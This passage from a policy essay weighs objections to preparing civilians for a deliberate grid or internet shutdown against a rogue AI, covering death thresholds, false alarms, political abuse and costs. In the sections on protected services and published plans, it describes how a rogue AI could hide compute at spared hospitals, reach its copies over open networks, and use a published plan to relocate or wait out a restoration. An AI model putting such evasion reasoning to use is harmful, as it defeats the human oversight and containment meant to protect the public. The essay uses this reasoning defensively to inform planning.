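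Dillon's *Shelter-Evacuation Products*, a paper from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, estimates that the response in the first hours and days after a nuclear explosion in the United States might save more than 100,000 lives, and that better preparation could raise the number. The estimate is for an explosion, when officials at least know what has happened, so it doesn't predict how many people a plan would save in a shutdown.

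Leaders might also be more willing to order a shutdown that people could survive, as Gruetzemacher's case for deterrence assumes. He wants the case for acting to "unambiguously outweigh the risk of doing nothing", and preparation would help by reducing the deaths a leader has to accept.

The arithmetic supports him. In the earlier example, a shutdown that killed 10 million people saved lives on balance if the chance of a takeover was above 2.5%, since it would save 400 million people on average from a certain one. If preparation reduced the deaths from the shutdown by 45%, as in the example of the region, the threshold would fall to:

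5.5 million ÷ 400 million ≈ 1.4%

Nobody has tested whether leaders would behave this way. They might still hesitate because of the economic damage, or because they didn't believe the AI was dangerous.

### Would leaders shut things down too readily?

If preparation makes leaders readier to act against a real takeover attempt, it will probably make them readier to act on a false alarm too. In the regional example, the two measures cut deaths per shutdown from 980 to about 540. If shutdowns caused by false alarms became more than about 1.8 times as common (980 ÷ 540), the measures would no longer reduce total deaths from false alarms. More frequent shutdowns would also do more economic damage.

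Governments could respond by requiring as much evidence for a survivable shutdown as for a deadly one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a warning scale that could help. Level 2 covers isolated incidents or several research findings that point to the same problem. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, evidence that an AI is concealing its strategy, and measurable harm. At level 5, controls have failed and few options for containment remain. A plan could forbid regional blackouts below level 4.

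But a strict standard of evidence would reduce the benefit Gruetzemacher hopes for. It would also be hard to maintain, because an official who believes a shutdown will do little harm may feel less need to check whether the threat is real.

Leaders might also use a shutdown against their political opponents. The campaign group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many of them during protests, elections or conflicts. In 2025, Russia began cutting mobile internet across many regions, citing the danger from Ukrainian drones. It then published a list of approved services that would keep working, including government services and large Russian websites. The list made the shutdowns less disruptive, which may have helped the government continue them.

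Even a democracy can give its government new powers over AI without enough checks on them. Smith (2026) reports in the UnHerd article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the British government proposed another clause in October 2026 that would give it very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* also finds that the bill gives more power to the government than to those who would scrutinize it.

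The best reply is to combine a shutdown that civilians can survive with strict limits on who can order it. A plan could require agreement from an independent technical body, a report to the legislature within days and a court's permission to continue. The plan could also keep emergency calls and independent news running, which would make a shutdown less useful to a government trying to hide violence. A government that ignored its courts could ignore these rules too, but it could probably shut down the internet even without a harm-limiting plan.

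False alarms and abuse remain strong objections, particularly to powers to shut down networks. A ruler might want to cut off communications for many reasons, but would have little to gain from abusing a stockpile of insulin. Governments could therefore build stockpiles now and be much more cautious about creating new powers.

### Could protected services shelter the AI?

An AI could use a list of services to keep running to decide where to hide. A server with eight advanced AI chips uses around 10 kilowatts, which might go unnoticed at a hospital that uses several megawatts. If the hospital also kept its network connection, the AI could reach copies of itself elsewhere.

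Planners can avoid much of this danger by protecting what people need rather than every computer that helps provide it. A water pump with a diesel engine and a manual switch, or a refrigerator full of insulin, can run through a shutdown without giving an AI anything to compute with. Where a hospital needs computers, staff could use spare machines that have never been connected to the internet, with copies of essential records updated in advance.

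Those copies would be out of date, and someone could still bring an infected machine into the hospital. Remote medical services are harder to protect because they need a network to work. Defenders would have to either keep the connection open and risk the AI using it, or cut it and accept that some patients who needed it would die. The objection is therefore a weak argument against stockpiling food and medicine but a much stronger one against keeping networks open.

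### What would a published plan give away?

An AI that read the plan would know which systems defenders meant to shut down first, which they would spare and when they expected to restore the rest. It could move its copies, prepare to use the spared systems or wait for the rest to be restored. Keeping the plan on paper would help, but thousands of hospital managers, engineers and local officials would still need to know their own part in it, and exercises would reveal more.

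Governments don't have to publish the whole plan. Households need to know how much water to store, and clinics need to know how long their generators must run, but neither needs to know how defenders would find the AI. Knowing that a city has two weeks' supply of medicine wouldn't help an AI much, and might help deter it. The limits on who may order a shutdown should also be public, because voters and courts can't enforce secret rules.

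The objection is still strong for the order of shutdown, the exact list of protected networks and the checks defenders would make before restoring service. Keeping these secret makes mistakes harder to find. A small group of outside reviewers could look for services missing from the list, as gas facilities were in Texas, but they might overlook something that a public review would have caught.

### Would prevention be a better use of the money?

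Vermeer concludes that preventing a rogue AI from spreading is of "paramount importance" because the tools for stopping one afterward are unreliable. Money spent on emergency generators can't also pay for safety research or for testing AI models before release. If a takeover would kill 4 billion people, prevention that lowered its chance by even one percentage point would save 40 million lives on average, more than any regional plan could.

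Nobody knows how much money it would take to buy that percentage point, however, and the money for waterworks usually comes from a different budget. Local power also has uses that don't depend on AI. Suppose it would cost $200 million to install in the example region and would last for 20 years. Both figures are invented. If it saved 350 people in a ten-day blackout, and each life counted as $13 million, roughly the value US agencies use when they assess safety rules, it would be worth the money if the chance of such a blackout over those 20 years was above:

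$200 million ÷ (350 × $13 million) ≈ 4%

Storms, equipment failures and ordinary cyberattacks could account for much of that 4%. Jackson (2026) also writes in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become a lasting feature of economies that rely on AI. Most of these incidents would fall far short of a takeover attempt, but they might still force hospitals to work without their usual systems.

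Gruetzemacher argues that preparation is politically easier than slowing down AI development and technically more certain than making AI safe. The lack of government action on emergency food suggests that preparation isn't very easy politically. Politicians may be reluctant to pay for food stocks that nobody will see unless there is a catastrophe.

The objection is weak against measures that would also help in a hurricane, such as backup power for water pumps. It is stronger against measures that only a worldwide shutdown would require, such as enough emergency food production to feed a country for a year. Before funding those, a government should ask whether the same money could reduce the chance of needing a shutdown.
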